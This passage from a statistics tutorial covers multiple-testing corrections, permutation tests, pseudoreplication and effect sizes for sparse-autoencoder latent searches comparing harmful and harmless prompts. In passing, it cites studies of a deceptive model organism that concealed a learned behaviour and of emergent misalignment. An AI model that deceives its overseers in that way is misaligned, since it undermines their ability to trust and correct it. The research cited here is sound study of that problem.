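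Software usually reports each feature's adjusted p-value, which is the lowest level $\alpha$ at which the procedure would declare the feature significant. For BH, the researcher multiplies the $i$-th smallest p-value by $m/i$, then lowers any result that is larger than the smallest one below it in the table to match that one. The value at rank 2 is 0.011 × 10/2 = 0.055, which drops to 0.043 to match rank 3. For Holm, the researcher multiplies by $m-i+1$ instead, then raises any result that is smaller than the largest one above it to match that one.

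Hemerik warns that adjusted p-values have no meaning on their own, because they can depend on the other p-values in the family. If the features at ranks 3 to 5 had p-values of 0.30, the feature with p = 0.011 would have an adjusted value of 0.055 and would no longer be on the list. Hemerik also warns against choosing $\alpha$ after seeing the adjusted values, because doing so can invalidate the guarantee.

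With $R$ discoveries, the BH cutoff is $R$ times Bonferroni's, so it loosens when the data contain more differences. Yu and Olson found about 340 significant latents among 12,288, which puts their cutoff near 0.0014, compared with 0.000004 for Bonferroni. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) applied BH to tests on clusters of neurons in image classifiers. The cutoff was 0.025, half the uncorrected threshold, so about half of the tests must have been significant.

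### Why BH controls the FDR

Wang (2022), in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, gives a short proof that the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure controls the false discovery rate when p-values are independent. If BH selects $R$ features, each null feature among them adds $1/R$ to the proportion of false discoveries, and unselected features add nothing. The proof calculates the average contribution of each null feature and sums these averages.

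Take one null feature $j$, and let $R_j$ be the number of discoveries there would be if its p-value were 0. If BH accepts feature $j$ anyway, lowering its p-value to 0 does not change the length of the list, so $R_j=R$. It follows that BH accepts feature $j$ exactly when $p_j\le\alpha R_j/m$. Because $R_j$ depends only on the other p-values, it carries no information about $p_j$ when the tests are independent. If $R_j=r$, the feature therefore has at most an $\alpha r/m$ chance of acceptance, and its average contribution is at most

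$$\frac{\alpha r}{m}\times\frac1r=\frac{\alpha}{m}.$$

The list length $r$ cancels because a longer list has a looser cutoff, which makes a false discovery more likely, but each false discovery is a smaller fraction of the list. Adding up the contributions of all $m_0$ null features gives an FDR of at most $\alpha m_0/m$, which is never more than $\alpha$.

### What the FDR does not promise

The 5% is an average over hypothetical repetitions of the search with new prompts, so the false share of any one list can be far higher. If no latent differs between the groups, every discovery is false, and the false share is 0 for an empty list and 1 for any other. Wang points out that the FDR in this case equals the probability of finding anything. Up to one such search in 20 will therefore produce a list containing only false discoveries.

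The FDR also doesn't give the chance that any single latent is a false discovery. Suppose again that 384 latents truly differ, that all of them have p-values below 0.0001, and that the other 16,000 are independent null latents. The BH cutoff will be close to 0.0012, and the list will contain about 404 latents, about 20 of them false discoveries. Only one or two null latents will have p-values below 0.0001, so roughly the last 18 entries on the list will all be false discoveries. Their adjusted p-values will run from about 0.004 to 0.05, so it would be badly wrong to read an adjusted p-value of 0.02 as a 2% chance that one of these latents is a false discovery.

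Some methods give a stronger guarantee about the particular list of discoveries a researcher obtains. Hemerik describes false discovery exceedance control, which limits the probability that the share of false discoveries exceeds a chosen level. For instance, a researcher could require at least 95% confidence that no more than a tenth of the list is false. This is less strict than requiring that the list contain no false discoveries.

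### Dependence between latents

Latents in the same SAE are statistically dependent, since they are all computed from the same activations and many respond to related kinds of text. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid, but strong positive dependence makes them stricter than necessary. For example, if every latent had an exact copy, there would be only 8,192 distinct tests, but Bonferroni would still divide the significance level by 16,384.

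BH also remains valid under a condition called positive regression dependence on a subset. In simple terms, a small p-value for one true null hypothesis must not make small p-values in the other tests less likely (*False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power*, 2024). The paper describes this condition as typical of brain imaging. Hod and colleagues stated that BH relies on independent experiments, but BH does not require independence.

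It is unclear whether SAE latents meet the condition. Training encourages an SAE to reconstruct each activation from few latents, so when one latent fires, a similar one may be less likely to fire. Two-sided tests reduce the effect of this negative correlation, because a latent that falls when another rises can also get a small p-value. But the correlations among thousands of latents have no simple pattern, and no general proof covers two-sided tests on such latents.

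The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure controls the FDR under any form of dependence. It is BH with $\alpha$ divided by

$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1m ,$$

which is about 10.3 for 16,384 tests. A 5% target thus requires running BH at about 0.49%. For the ten p-values in the table, the factor is 2.93 and only the feature with p = 0.001 survives. With 16,384 tests, the cutoff is even lower than Bonferroni's unless the list has at least 11 latents, so the procedure is a poor choice when few latents differ.

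*Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) describes the loss of power from such worst-case methods as substantial, and mentions knockoffs, which use artificial control copies of the features, as an alternative in some settings. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) proves that BH keeps some control of the FDR under negative dependence without the Benjamini-Yekutieli factor, and predicts that others will find tighter bounds. Ordinary BH seems a reasonable default for most latent searches, and comparing its results with those from Benjamini-Yekutieli shows how much they rely on BH's assumption about dependence.

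Even when BH controls the FDR, dependence can make individual lists much less reliable. Suppose the 16,000 null latents form 32 blocks, each containing 500 near-identical copies of one latent. The copies have practically the same p-value, so a block enters the list whole or not at all. One block would extend the list from 384 latents to 884, and it enters if its p-value is at most 0.05 × 884/16,384, or about 0.0027. With 32 blocks, at least one will enter in about 8% of searches, and at least 57% of the list will then be false. The other 92% of searches will have no false discoveries. The false share averages just under 5% across searches, as BH guarantees, but it isn't close to 5% in any single search.

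Real latents are rarely exact copies, so the effect will usually be milder. Still, 50 similar latents on a list may amount to one piece of evidence. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) searches DNA and RNA sequences for properties that separate two classes. It groups features whose rank correlation is at least 0.8 in absolute value and reports results for each group as well as for each feature.

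### Shuffling the labels

A researcher can also measure the effect of dependence from the data. Label permutation keeps the table of activations fixed and randomly reassigns the "harmful" and "harmless" labels to its rows, with the group sizes unchanged. Any difference between the shuffled groups is due to chance. The researcher tests all the latents again after each shuffle, for thousands of rounds. Every latent receives the same shuffled labels in each round, so the correlations between latents stay intact.

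For a single latent, the permutation p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{B+1},$$

where $B$ is the number of shuffles and $b$ is the number that gave a difference at least as large as the real one. Adding 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possibilities and keeps the p-value above zero. It also means that 100,000 shuffles cannot give a p-value below about 0.00001, which is too coarse for the Bonferroni cutoff here.

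Shuffling the labels does not change the ranks, so the rank-sum test can be run 100,000 times on thousands of features without ranking the values again each time. Saveliev and colleagues rank each column once, write all the shuffled labels as a matrix of zeros and ones, and get every rank sum from one matrix multiplication.

The Westfall-Young method uses the shuffles to control the family-wise error rate. For each shuffle, the researcher records the smallest p-value among all the latents. A latent's adjusted p-value is the share of shuffles in which this minimum was at or below the latent's p-value on the real labels. This share estimates how often the best result from a search on random labels would be at least as good.

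The earlier example, with four prompts per group and a p-value of 2/70 for perfect separation, shows how this accounts for dependence. Suppose a second latent ranks the eight prompts in the same order as the first. It separates the groups perfectly in the same two groupings, so the adjusted p-value stays at 2/70. If the second latent instead splits the prompts into a different four and four, two more groupings give perfect separation, and the adjusted p-value rises to 4/70, or 0.057. Bonferroni gives 4/70 in both cases.

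In a large SAE with many similar latents, the Westfall-Young cutoff can be much higher than Bonferroni's. If the 16,384 latents consisted of 32 independent sets of identical copies, it would be about 0.0016, more than 500 times Bonferroni's. Latents that fire on only a few prompts also widen the gap. Their p-values can never be very small, so they hardly affect the smallest p-value across latents, whereas Bonferroni counts each of them as a full test. The comparison with random labels in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* is a version of the Westfall-Young idea.

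Shuffling the labels also gives a direct estimate of the share of false positives among the latents that pass any cutoff. The estimate is the average number that pass with shuffled labels divided by the number that pass with the real ones. If 400 latents have p-values below 0.001 with the real labels, and an average of 12 do with shuffled ones, the estimate is 12/400, or 3%. Saveliev and colleagues report this figure because readers without a background in multiple testing can act on it. The variation in this count between shuffles also matters. If most shuffles give no latents and a few give hundreds, the latents form blocks that tend to pass together, and the average is a poor guide to how many false positives are in the actual list.

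The shuffles have to follow the design of the prompts, so with matched pairs the researcher should swap labels only within pairs. A permutation test checks whether the two groups have identical distributions, so it doesn't fix the rank-sum test's sensitivity to unequal spreads. It also cannot expose a confound, as Saveliev and colleagues note, because a confound that predicts the label can produce a low p-value just as a real signal can.

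### BH or Holm?

The choice of correction depends on what the researcher will do with the list of significant features. In the GPT-2 audit, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose the Holm correction because they planned to examine each significant latent by hand.

A good reason to use Holm's correction instead of FDR control is that people can find a plausible story for almost any latent once they see its label. If a paper will make a claim about one particular latent, the researcher needs protection against that latent being a fluke, and limiting the average share of false discoveries in the list doesn't provide it. Holm's guarantee also covers any subset of the list, because if the whole list has no false discoveries, no part of it has any. Saving reading time is a weak reason by itself, because a list of 300 latents with a 5% FDR would contain only about 15 false leads on average.

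BH suits a first screen whose candidates will be tested further, for example on held-out prompts, because later tests can remove false discoveries but can't recover latents that the screen missed. With 100 prompts per group and no ties, a latent needs an AUROC of about 0.69 (or 0.31 in the other direction) to pass Holm's cutoff, but only about 0.63 to pass BH's when there are 404 discoveries.

Neither correction makes the latents' ranking stable. The top latent in the GPT-2 audit had a Holm-adjusted p-value below $10^{-10}$, but when Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated the prompts with five different random seeds, that latent ranked first in only one run.

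Saveliev and colleagues report BH, Benjamini-Yekutieli and Westfall-Young results side by side instead of choosing one correction. This works well if the researcher decides in advance which result will support the main claim. Otherwise, the researcher may be tempted to pick whichever correction gives the list of features they prefer.

### What counts as the family?

The researcher has to define the family of tests that each correction covers, and researchers often search more than one table of activations. For example, twelve layers, two SAEs per layer and five pooling rules make 120 searches and almost two million tests. If no latent differs anywhere and the researcher corrects each search separately at the 5% level, up to six searches on average will still produce a false positive. Presenting only the search with the strongest result would hide this risk. Bonferroni correction across all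 the tests would require a p-value below about $2.5\times10^{-8}$.

A sensible rule is to include in the family every test whose result could have led to the claim. If the researcher chose layer 8 before seeing any results, the tests on layer 8 can form a family. But if the researcher chose it because it gave the most discoveries, the family includes the tests on all the layers. The same applies to pooling rules and SAEs, including any that the researcher tried and left out of the paper.

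Merging everything into one BH family can make false positives more likely in layers with no real differences. Suppose one layer has 384 latents that truly differ and 16,000 independent null latents, while a second layer has 16,384 null latents. If the second layer is corrected separately at the 5% level, usually none of its latents will pass. In a combined family, the strong results from the first layer raise the p-value cutoff for both layers to about 0.0006. About ten latents from the second layer will then pass, all of them false, although the FDR of the combined list is still below 5%. A researcher who wants to say which layers contain differences therefore needs an error guarantee for each layer and some correction for the number of layers.

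Overlapping tests are easier to handle. If all five pooling rules gave identical p-values for every latent, combining them would make Bonferroni five times stricter but wouldn't change which latents BH selects, because the numbers of discoveries and tests would both grow fivefold. Westfall-Young can also account for the overlap. In each round, the researcher shuffles the prompt labels once, reruns the search over every layer, SAE and pooling rule, and records the smallest p-value overall.

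The researcher can also shrink the family of tests beforehand, as long as the filter does not use the labels. Saveliev and colleagues remove features that never vary and features that are nonzero on fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the sequences. If 65% of the latents in the running example never fired, as in the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues, removing them would leave about 5,734 tests and raise the Bonferroni cutoff to $8.7\times10^{-6}$. Removing latents because their group means look similar would not be safe, since that filter uses the labels.

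*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* tested how several kinds of change to a prompt related to performance on five groups of tasks, and applied BH to all 60 combinations as one declared family. Eleven had uncorrected p-values below 0.05, compared with about three expected by chance, and two remained significant after correction. Some of the other nine are therefore probably real, but the p-values do not show which, and the paper reported them in a separate tier of exploratory results. If it had corrected the 12 tests for each task group separately, a single result could have passed with a p-value of 0.004, instead of the 0.0008 needed in a family of 60.

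## How many prompts are needed, and what counts as one observation?

Correcting for thousands of tests requires very small p-values, which a small set of prompts cannot produce. With 10 prompts per group, there are 184,756 ways to label 10 of the 20 prompts as harmful. If a latent is higher on every harmful prompt than on any harmless one, only the reverse labeling would be as extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 2/184,756, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The Bonferroni cutoff for 16,384 latents is 3.05 × 10⁻⁶, so even a latent that separates the groups perfectly would not be significant.

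### The smallest possible p-value

The table gives the smallest possible p-value for several group sizes, assuming no ties. It also shows how many of the 16,384 latents must separate the groups perfectly for those latents to pass BH at the 5% level, and how many would separate them perfectly by chance, in either direction, if none truly differed.

| Prompts per group | Smallest exact p-value | Perfect latents BH needs | Perfect latents expected by chance |
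|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.029 | 9,363 | 468 |
| 5 | 0.0079 | 2,601 | 130 |
| 8 | 0.00016 | 51 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.000011 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 11 | 0.0000028 | 1 | 0.05 |

With 10 prompts per group, BH accepts perfect latents if there are at least four of them. It also accepts a single perfect latent if seven others each have only one harmful-harmless pair in the wrong order. With 11 prompts per group, a single perfect latent passes by itself, even under Bonferroni.

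The groups need not be equal in size. Five failures and 35 successes can be arranged in 658,008 ways, just enough for a latent that separates them perfectly to pass Bonferroni, although the result would then depend on only five failures. Even with perfect separation, the normal approximation needs 16 prompts per group to reach Bonferroni's cutoff. With 10 per group and the same separation, it gives a p-value of about 0.0002, nearly 20 times the exact value.

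These are minimums for perfect latents, and most latents worth finding are imperfect. A common approximation, Noether's formula, gives the number of prompts per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting a latent with a given AUROC:

$$n\approx\frac{(z_\alpha+0.84)^2}{6\,(\text{AUROC}-0.5)^2}.$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is the number of standard deviations needed to reach the p-value cutoff. It is 1.96 for a single test at 0.05 and 4.67 for Bonferroni with 16,384 latents. The BH column uses the cutoff of about 0.0012 from the earlier example with 404 discoveries.

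| AUROC | One test at 0.05 | BH, 404 discoveries | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 131 | 276 | 506 |
| 0.7 | 33 | 69 | 126 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 31 | 56 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 17 | 32 |

Testing 16,384 latents instead of one therefore takes only about four times as many prompts, even with the strictest correction. Detecting an AUROC half as far from 0.5 also takes four times as many. The formula assumes few ties, so it underestimates the number of prompts needed for sparse latents. A researcher who can generate prompts easily may use tens of thousands, but then even tiny differences become statistically significant.

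### The limit of random shuffles

The number of shuffles also limits how small a permutation test's p-value can be. A thousand random shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/1001, however many prompts there are. For one latent to pass Bonferroni in the running example, the researcher needs at least 327,679 shuffles, and at that minimum, no shuffle can give a result as extreme as the real one.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed what happens when software ignores this limit. Many programs divided the number of shuffles that matched the real result by the total number of shuffles, without adding 1 to each, so a p-value could be exactly zero. With 30,000 genes and 1,000 shuffles, about 30 genes get a p-value of zero even if no gene differs, and no correction can remove them because zero is below every cutoff. With 16,384 latents and 1,000 shuffles,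 the same mistake would produce about 16 false discoveries. It raises the false positive rate of a single test at 0.05 only to 0.051, but at Bonferroni's cutoff for that many latents, the rate is more than 300 times too high.

When a p-value is the smallest that the number of shuffles allows, researchers should say so. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran tests with 10,000 shuffles and states that a p-value written as 10⁻⁴ is this minimum, not an estimate. The Westfall-Young method largely avoids the problem because its p-values are already corrected for multiple testing, and 1,000 shuffles are enough to show that one is below 0.05.

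### Latents that rarely fire

A sparse latent has a limit of its own, which depends on how many prompts activate it. Suppose a latent fires on 5 of 200 prompts, all of them harmful, with 100 prompts per group. If the labels were arbitrary, all five would fall in the harmful group with probability

$$\frac{100\times99\times98\times97\times96}{200\times199\times198\times197\times196}\approx0.030 .$$

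The two-sided p-value is twice that, or about 0.06. Stronger firing would not lower it, because the five active prompts already rank above all the others. This latent therefore cannot be significant at 0.05 even if it is the only one tested. To pass Bonferroni, a latent must fire on at least 19 of the 200 prompts. To pass the BH cutoff of 0.0012, it must fire on at least 11.

For the same latent, the normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.024, which is below the smallest exact p-value possible with these data. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) avoided this problem by calculating every rank-sum p-value from the exact distribution, given the observed ties. Some comparisons had six simulation runs in one group and two in the other, so their smallest possible p-value was 2/28, or about 0.07. Bin Tareaf reported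 these comparisons as descriptive only.

Latents that fire too rarely to ever reach significance still count as tests, so they make the cutoff stricter for all the others. Researchers therefore often remove them before testing. *Filtering for increased power for microarray data analysis* (Hackstadt and Hess, 2009) compared several filters on three gene-expression data sets. Removing genes that were seldom detected or that varied little consistently increased the number of discoveries.

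Such a filter can easily depend on the labels by accident. For example, a filter might keep every latent active on at least 10% of the prompts in either group. A latent that fires on 10 of the 200 prompts then passes only if all 10 are in the same group. If 2,000 null latents fire on exactly 10 prompts, about three will pass, each with a p-value of 0.0015. The Bonferroni cutoff for three tests is 0.017, so all three become false discoveries. The filter has kept only the null latents with small p-values from these 2,000. *Filtering, FDR and power* (van Iterson, Boer and Menezes, 2010) showed that a correction is biased whenever a filter does not remove null features evenly across the range of p-values.

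Filtering latents by a rule based on all 200 prompts together, such as "active on at least 19", is safe with a permutation test. The test compares the real labels with other labellings of the same 200 values. The rule depends only on those values, so it gives the same result for every labelling and does not select for small p-values. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* (Love, Huber and Anders, 2014) applies the same principle to genes, filtering them by average expression across all samples. For SAE latents, the number of prompts on which a latent fires is a better criterion than its average activation, because latents differ in scale and one that fires weakly but often can still be testable.

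The threshold should depend on the number of prompts. With 5,000 prompts, a rule that keeps latents active on at least 1% of them requires 50 active prompts. With 200 prompts, the same rule requires only two and keeps many latents that could never pass the test. Tarone's 1990 method sets the threshold automatically for Bonferroni by counting only the tests whose smallest possible p-value is below the resulting cutoff. If 4,000 of the 16,384 latents fire on at least 17 of the 200 prompts, the cutoff becomes 0.05/4,000, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. Seventeen is the fewest active prompts with which a latent can reach this cutoff, so those 4,000 latents form the family.

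Filtering can discard latents that matter. If only 5 of the 100 harmful prompts concern forged documents, a latent that detects this topic perfectly will fire on only those five and be filtered out. The data couldn't have confirmed it anyway, but its absence from the final list isn't evidence that the model lacks such a latent. If the latent fires on 5% of harmful prompts and on no harmless ones, the researcher needs about 400 prompts per group for a 50% chance that it passes the Bonferroni threshold, and about 520 for a 90% chance. The researcher could use fewer prompts by comparing 100 about forged documents with 100 harmless ones.

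### Tokens are not independent observations

The calculations so far treat each prompt as one independent observation. Testing tokens instead of prompts gives many more values per latent (5,000 from 100 prompts of 50 tokens each), but these values are not independent. Tokens from the same prompt share its topic, language and style, so a second token adds less information than a second prompt would.

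The design effect measures the loss. Suppose each prompt has $k$ tokens, a latent's values have variance $\sigma^2$, and any two tokens in the same prompt have correlation $\rho$. The sum of the $k$ values has variance $k\sigma^2$ from the tokens themselves and $k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2$ from the pairs. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the prompt's mean:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl[1+(k-1)\rho\bigr].$$

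The term in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. For 50 tokens and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 5,000 tokens carry about as much information as 5,000/15.7, or 318, independent ones. Using 500 tokens per prompt, or 50,000 in total, would raise this figure only to 332, and no prompt length could raise it above 100/0.3, or 333.

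A test that treats the 5,000 tokens in each group as independent underestimates the standard error by a factor of √15.7, or about 4. Roughly 62% of null latents will then have p-values below 0.05, and 24% will pass even the Bonferroni cutoff. If every latent in the running example had this much within-prompt correlation, there would be about 3,900 false discoveries even with Bonferroni. In practice, the correlation varies by latent. One that responds to commas may have almost none, while one that responds to medical text may be active throughout some prompts and inactive in others. Token-level tests therefore produce false discoveries mainly among topic latents, which also tend to have the most persuasive labels.

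### Evidence from single-cell biology

Treating dependent measurements as independent is called pseudoreplication. Biologists have studied it closely in single-cell sequencing, which measures gene expression in thousands of cells from a few people or animals. Cells from one person resemble each other much as tokens from one prompt do.

*A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies* (Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld, 2021) simulated two groups with no difference between them, matching the variation within and between individuals in real data. Each group had 5 to 40 individuals, with 50 to 500 cells per individual. One popular test, which treats each cell as an observation, had a false positive rate of 56% to 89% at the 0.05 threshold. More cells per individual raised the rate, and more individuals did not lower it. Adding a term for the individual to the same test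 brought the rate to between 4% and 7%. Averaging each individual's cells before testing gave a rate of 2% to 3%.

The same problem occurs in real data. *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* (Squair, Gautier and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 methods on 18 data sets for which conventional sequencing of the same cell populations provided a reference answer. The six best methods all combined the cells of each biological sample before testing. Their advantage disappeared when Squair and colleagues applied them to individual cells or combined random sets of cells. When the researchers randomly divided untreated samples into two groups, tests on individual cells found hundreds of differing genes, mostly those that varied most between samples.

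Squair and colleagues then used a separate laboratory method to check 19 genes that had been significant under only one of two tests in mice with spinal cord injuries. The check confirmed 5 of the 6 genes found by a test on combined samples, but only 3 of the 13 found by a rank-sum test on individual cells. The numbers are small, but they agree with the other experiments. The rank-sum test was the most widely used test in the field. Its robustness to odd distributions does not help here, because it still assumes independent observations.

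Pseudoreplication can also make p-values far too small. According to *Perspectives on rigor and reproducibility in single cell genomics*, p-values near 10⁻¹⁰⁰ are not unusual in comparisons of half a dozen samples. A rank-sum test on one value per sample, with three samples in each group, could not give a p-value below 0.1.

Biologists disagree about the best remedy. Zimmerman and colleagues recommended mixed models, which estimate the variation within and between individuals, because averaging seemed too conservative. In *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods*, Murphy and Skene (2022) reran the comparison after adding genes that truly differed and testing every method on the same simulated data. At equal false positive rates, averaging detected the most true differences. They acknowledge that their simulation may not reflect how real individuals differ. Averaging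 is also faster, which makes it more practical for a search over thousands of latents. Squair and colleagues found that the best mixed models took an average of 13.5 hours for a single cell type, even on reduced data, while methods that combine cells took minutes.

In a search for separating features, the equivalent step is to pool each latent over the tokens of a prompt. The usual method already does this, so it avoids the error of treating tokens as independent observations, provided the prompts themselves are independent.

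### Templates, paraphrases and repeated samples

Prompts in a dataset are often related. A researcher may write 10 harmful templates and fill each with 10 nouns, ask a model for five paraphrases of every request, or sample 50 responses to one question and record activations on each. If activations on prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, then 100 prompts from 10 templates provide about as much information as 18 independent ones.

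Paraphrases may add especially little new information. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected responses from 42 models to 30 queries and their paraphrases. Responses to paraphrased prompts were nearly as similar to each other as responses to the original wording, and the similarity scores differed by only 0.04. The experiment compared texts, not activations, but its results don't support counting a paraphrase as a new prompt. For repeated samples, *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology, lists analyzing 1,000 completions as 1,000 independent participants among its threats to validity.

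In one experiment, Nadaf measured how often a model gave misaligned answers after training on narrow bad advice. Of 2,100 answers, 27.7% were misaligned, with a 95% confidence interval of 21.3% to 34.6% when each prompt and all its answers are treated as one cluster. If the answers were independent, the interval would be about 25.8% to 29.6%. Roughly 170 independent answers would give an interval as wide as the clustered one.

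Observations can also be related in less obvious ways than sharing a template. Yu and Olson studied proteins, which often share ancestry and therefore structure. They trained classifiers on all the latents together to recognise hazardous proteins, then tested them on held-out proteins. The best classifier had an AUROC of 0.877 when they split the proteins at random, but 0.817 when they kept each family of related proteins on the same side of the split. For a classifier trained on the raw activations of an earlier layer, AUROC fell from 0.722 to 0.592, not far above chance. With random splits, a classifier can score well by recognising relatives of its training proteins rather than hazard.

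The best classifier's AUROC also varied more across the five test sets. Its standard deviation rose from 0.025 to 0.102, and individual values ranged from 0.72 to 0.98 depending on which families each set contained. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, and one layer of Yu and Olson's second protein model showed no drop. But their rank-sum tests on single latents still counted each protein as one observation, so the p-values for the roughly 340 significant latents are probably too small, by an amount that depends on how many related proteins the data contain.

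### Testing at the right level

If all the prompts from a template belong to the same group, the template is the unit of observation. The simplest solution is to average each latent over the prompts of a template and test the averages. Alternatively, the researcher can keep the individual values and shuffle labels between whole templates, so that all the prompts from one template share a label. With either method, the p-value again has a lower limit. With 10 harmful and 10 harmless templates, that limit is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ however many prompts each template supplies, so the researcher needs more templates to find more features.

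When each template supplies prompts to both groups, as in matched pairs, dependence has the opposite effect, and ignoring the pairing makes the test too cautious. In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend compared responses in which a model concealed or confessed a behaviour it had learned in training. The data contained 3,573 pairs, but Hoffend used t-tests for independent groups and acknowledges that paired tests would have been more appropriate. If the two responses in a pair have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, so a t statistic of 4.0 becomes about 5.7. The mistake is therefore more likely to have hidden real differences than created false ones, unless many of the pairs came from the same few prompts.

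In the running example, a latent needs at least 20 pairs to pass Bonferroni with the signed-rank test or label swaps within pairs. The smallest possible p-value with 20 pairs is 2/2²⁰, or 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. If a template or topic has several prompts in each group, a stratified rank-sum test ranks the values within each template or topic and adds up the results. The corresponding permutation test shuffles labels only within each template or topic.

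A researcher can check the whole procedure by adapting Squair and colleagues' random division of untreated samples. The researcher divides the harmless templates at random into two groups, runs the full search, and repeats both steps many times. If the unit of observation is right, BH at the 5% level should find nothing in at least about 95% of the divisions. Frequent discoveries would mean that the test treats dependent values as independent, or that its p-values are inaccurate for latents this sparse.

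## How large is the difference between the groups?

A p-value is a poor measure of how well a feature separates the groups, because it depends on the number of prompts as well as the size of the difference. With 5,000 prompts per group, a latent with an AUROC of 0.53 has a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which passes even the Bonferroni cutoff for 16,384 latents. If we pick one harmful and one harmless prompt at random, the latent activates more strongly on the harmful one only 53% of the time. If the activations are normally distributed with equal spread, the two distributions share 96% of their area, and the best single cutoff classifies 52% of prompts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

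### Sample size and separation

For two groups of $n$ prompts each and no ties, the AUROC has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{6n}$ under the null hypothesis. The rank-sum test therefore gives a z-score of about

$$z\approx\sqrt{6n}\,\left(\text{AUROC}-\tfrac12\right).$$

Only the second factor measures separation. In the example, $\sqrt{30{,}000}$ is about 173, and multiplying it by 0.03 gives 5.2 standard deviations. The table shows the lowest AUROC that reaches the 4.67 standard deviations required by the Bonferroni correction. The last column gives the accuracy of the best cutoff for normally distributed data.

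| Prompts per group | Lowest AUROC that passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.93 | 85% |
| 100 | 0.69 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 54% |
| 5,000 | 0.53 | 52% |

With 20 prompts per group, a feature can pass an exact test with a somewhat lower AUROC than this approximation requires. Even so, a feature that just passes the test separates the groups strongly in the first row and almost not at all in the last.

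P-values can also be misleading within a single search, where every latent is tested on the same number of prompts. With 100 prompts per group, a neuron with no ties and an AUROC of 0.55 has a p-value of about 0.22. A latent that fires on 10 harmful prompts and no harmless ones has the same AUROC, but its exact p-value is 0.0015, because the many tied zeros reduce how much the AUROC varies by chance. Sorting latents by p-value can therefore give a different order from sorting them by how well they separate the groups.

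A confidence interval shows both the size of the difference and its uncertainty. The standard error $s$ from the Brunner-Munzel test gives an approximate 95% interval of AUROC ± 1.96$s$. For normal data, an AUROC of 0.69 with 100 prompts per group has an interval of about 0.62 to 0.76, and an AUROC of 0.53 with 5,000 per group has an interval of about 0.52 to 0.54. The second interval excludes 0.5, but even its upper end is too low for the feature to be useful for classifying prompts.

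### Measures of effect size

The full formula for Cohen's d is

$$d=\frac{\bar x_A-\bar x_B}{s_p},\qquad s_p^2=\frac{(n_A-1)s_A^2+(n_B-1)s_B^2}{n_A+n_B-2}.$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations within each group. Cohen's d is related to the t statistic from the ordinary t-test by $d=t\sqrt{1/n_A+1/n_B}$ (Lakens, 2013, *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*). Unlike d, the t statistic includes the sample size (*Meaningful Associations Redux*, 2025). Adding prompts makes the estimate of d more precise but doesn't systematically increase it, except for a small bias in tiny samples.

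Hedges' g corrects that bias, since d tends to overestimate the true difference when there are few observations:

$$g=d\left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_A+n_B)-9}\right).$$

For the latent with values of 5, 6, 7 and 9 on harmful prompts and 0, 1, 2 and 3 on harmless ones, d is 3.47 and g is 3.02. With 100 prompts per group, g is only 0.4% smaller than d.

Psychologists call the AUROC the probability of superiority or the common language effect size. Cliff's delta puts the same information on a scale from −1 to 1:

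$$\delta=P(A>B)-P(A<B)=2\,\text{AUROC}-1.$$

For two independent groups, the rank-biserial correlation equals Cliff's delta. The eight-prompt example with an AUROC of 0.69 has a Cliff's delta of 0.375. Some papers reverse the sign, so a reader needs to check which group counts as A.

Overlap is the area that the two groups' distributions share, from 0 for complete separation to 1 for identical distributions. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the densities,

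$$\text{overlap}=\int\min\bigl(f_A(x),f_B(x)\bigr)\,dx .$$

When the two groups are equally common, the most accurate rule based on the feature assigns each value to the group in which it is more likely. Its error rate is half the overlap, so its accuracy is 1 − overlap/2.

### Converting between the measures

If both groups are normal with the same standard deviation, $d$ determines all the other measures. In units of that standard deviation, the difference between a random value from A and a random value from B has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. The AUROC is therefore $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. The best cutoff is halfway between the means, $d/2$ standard deviations from each. Its accuracy is $\Phi(d/2)$, and the overlap is $2\Phi(-d/2)$ for positive $d$.

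| Cohen's d | AUROC | Cliff's delta | Overlap | Accuracy at the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 92% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 69% | 66% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 32% | 84% |

A d of 2 is roughly the difference in height between men and women. A random man is taller than a random woman about 92% of the time, but guessing a person's sex from height alone would be wrong for about one person in six. The AUROC (0.92) is higher than the accuracy (about five in six) because comparing two prompts, one from each group, is easier than classifying a single prompt.

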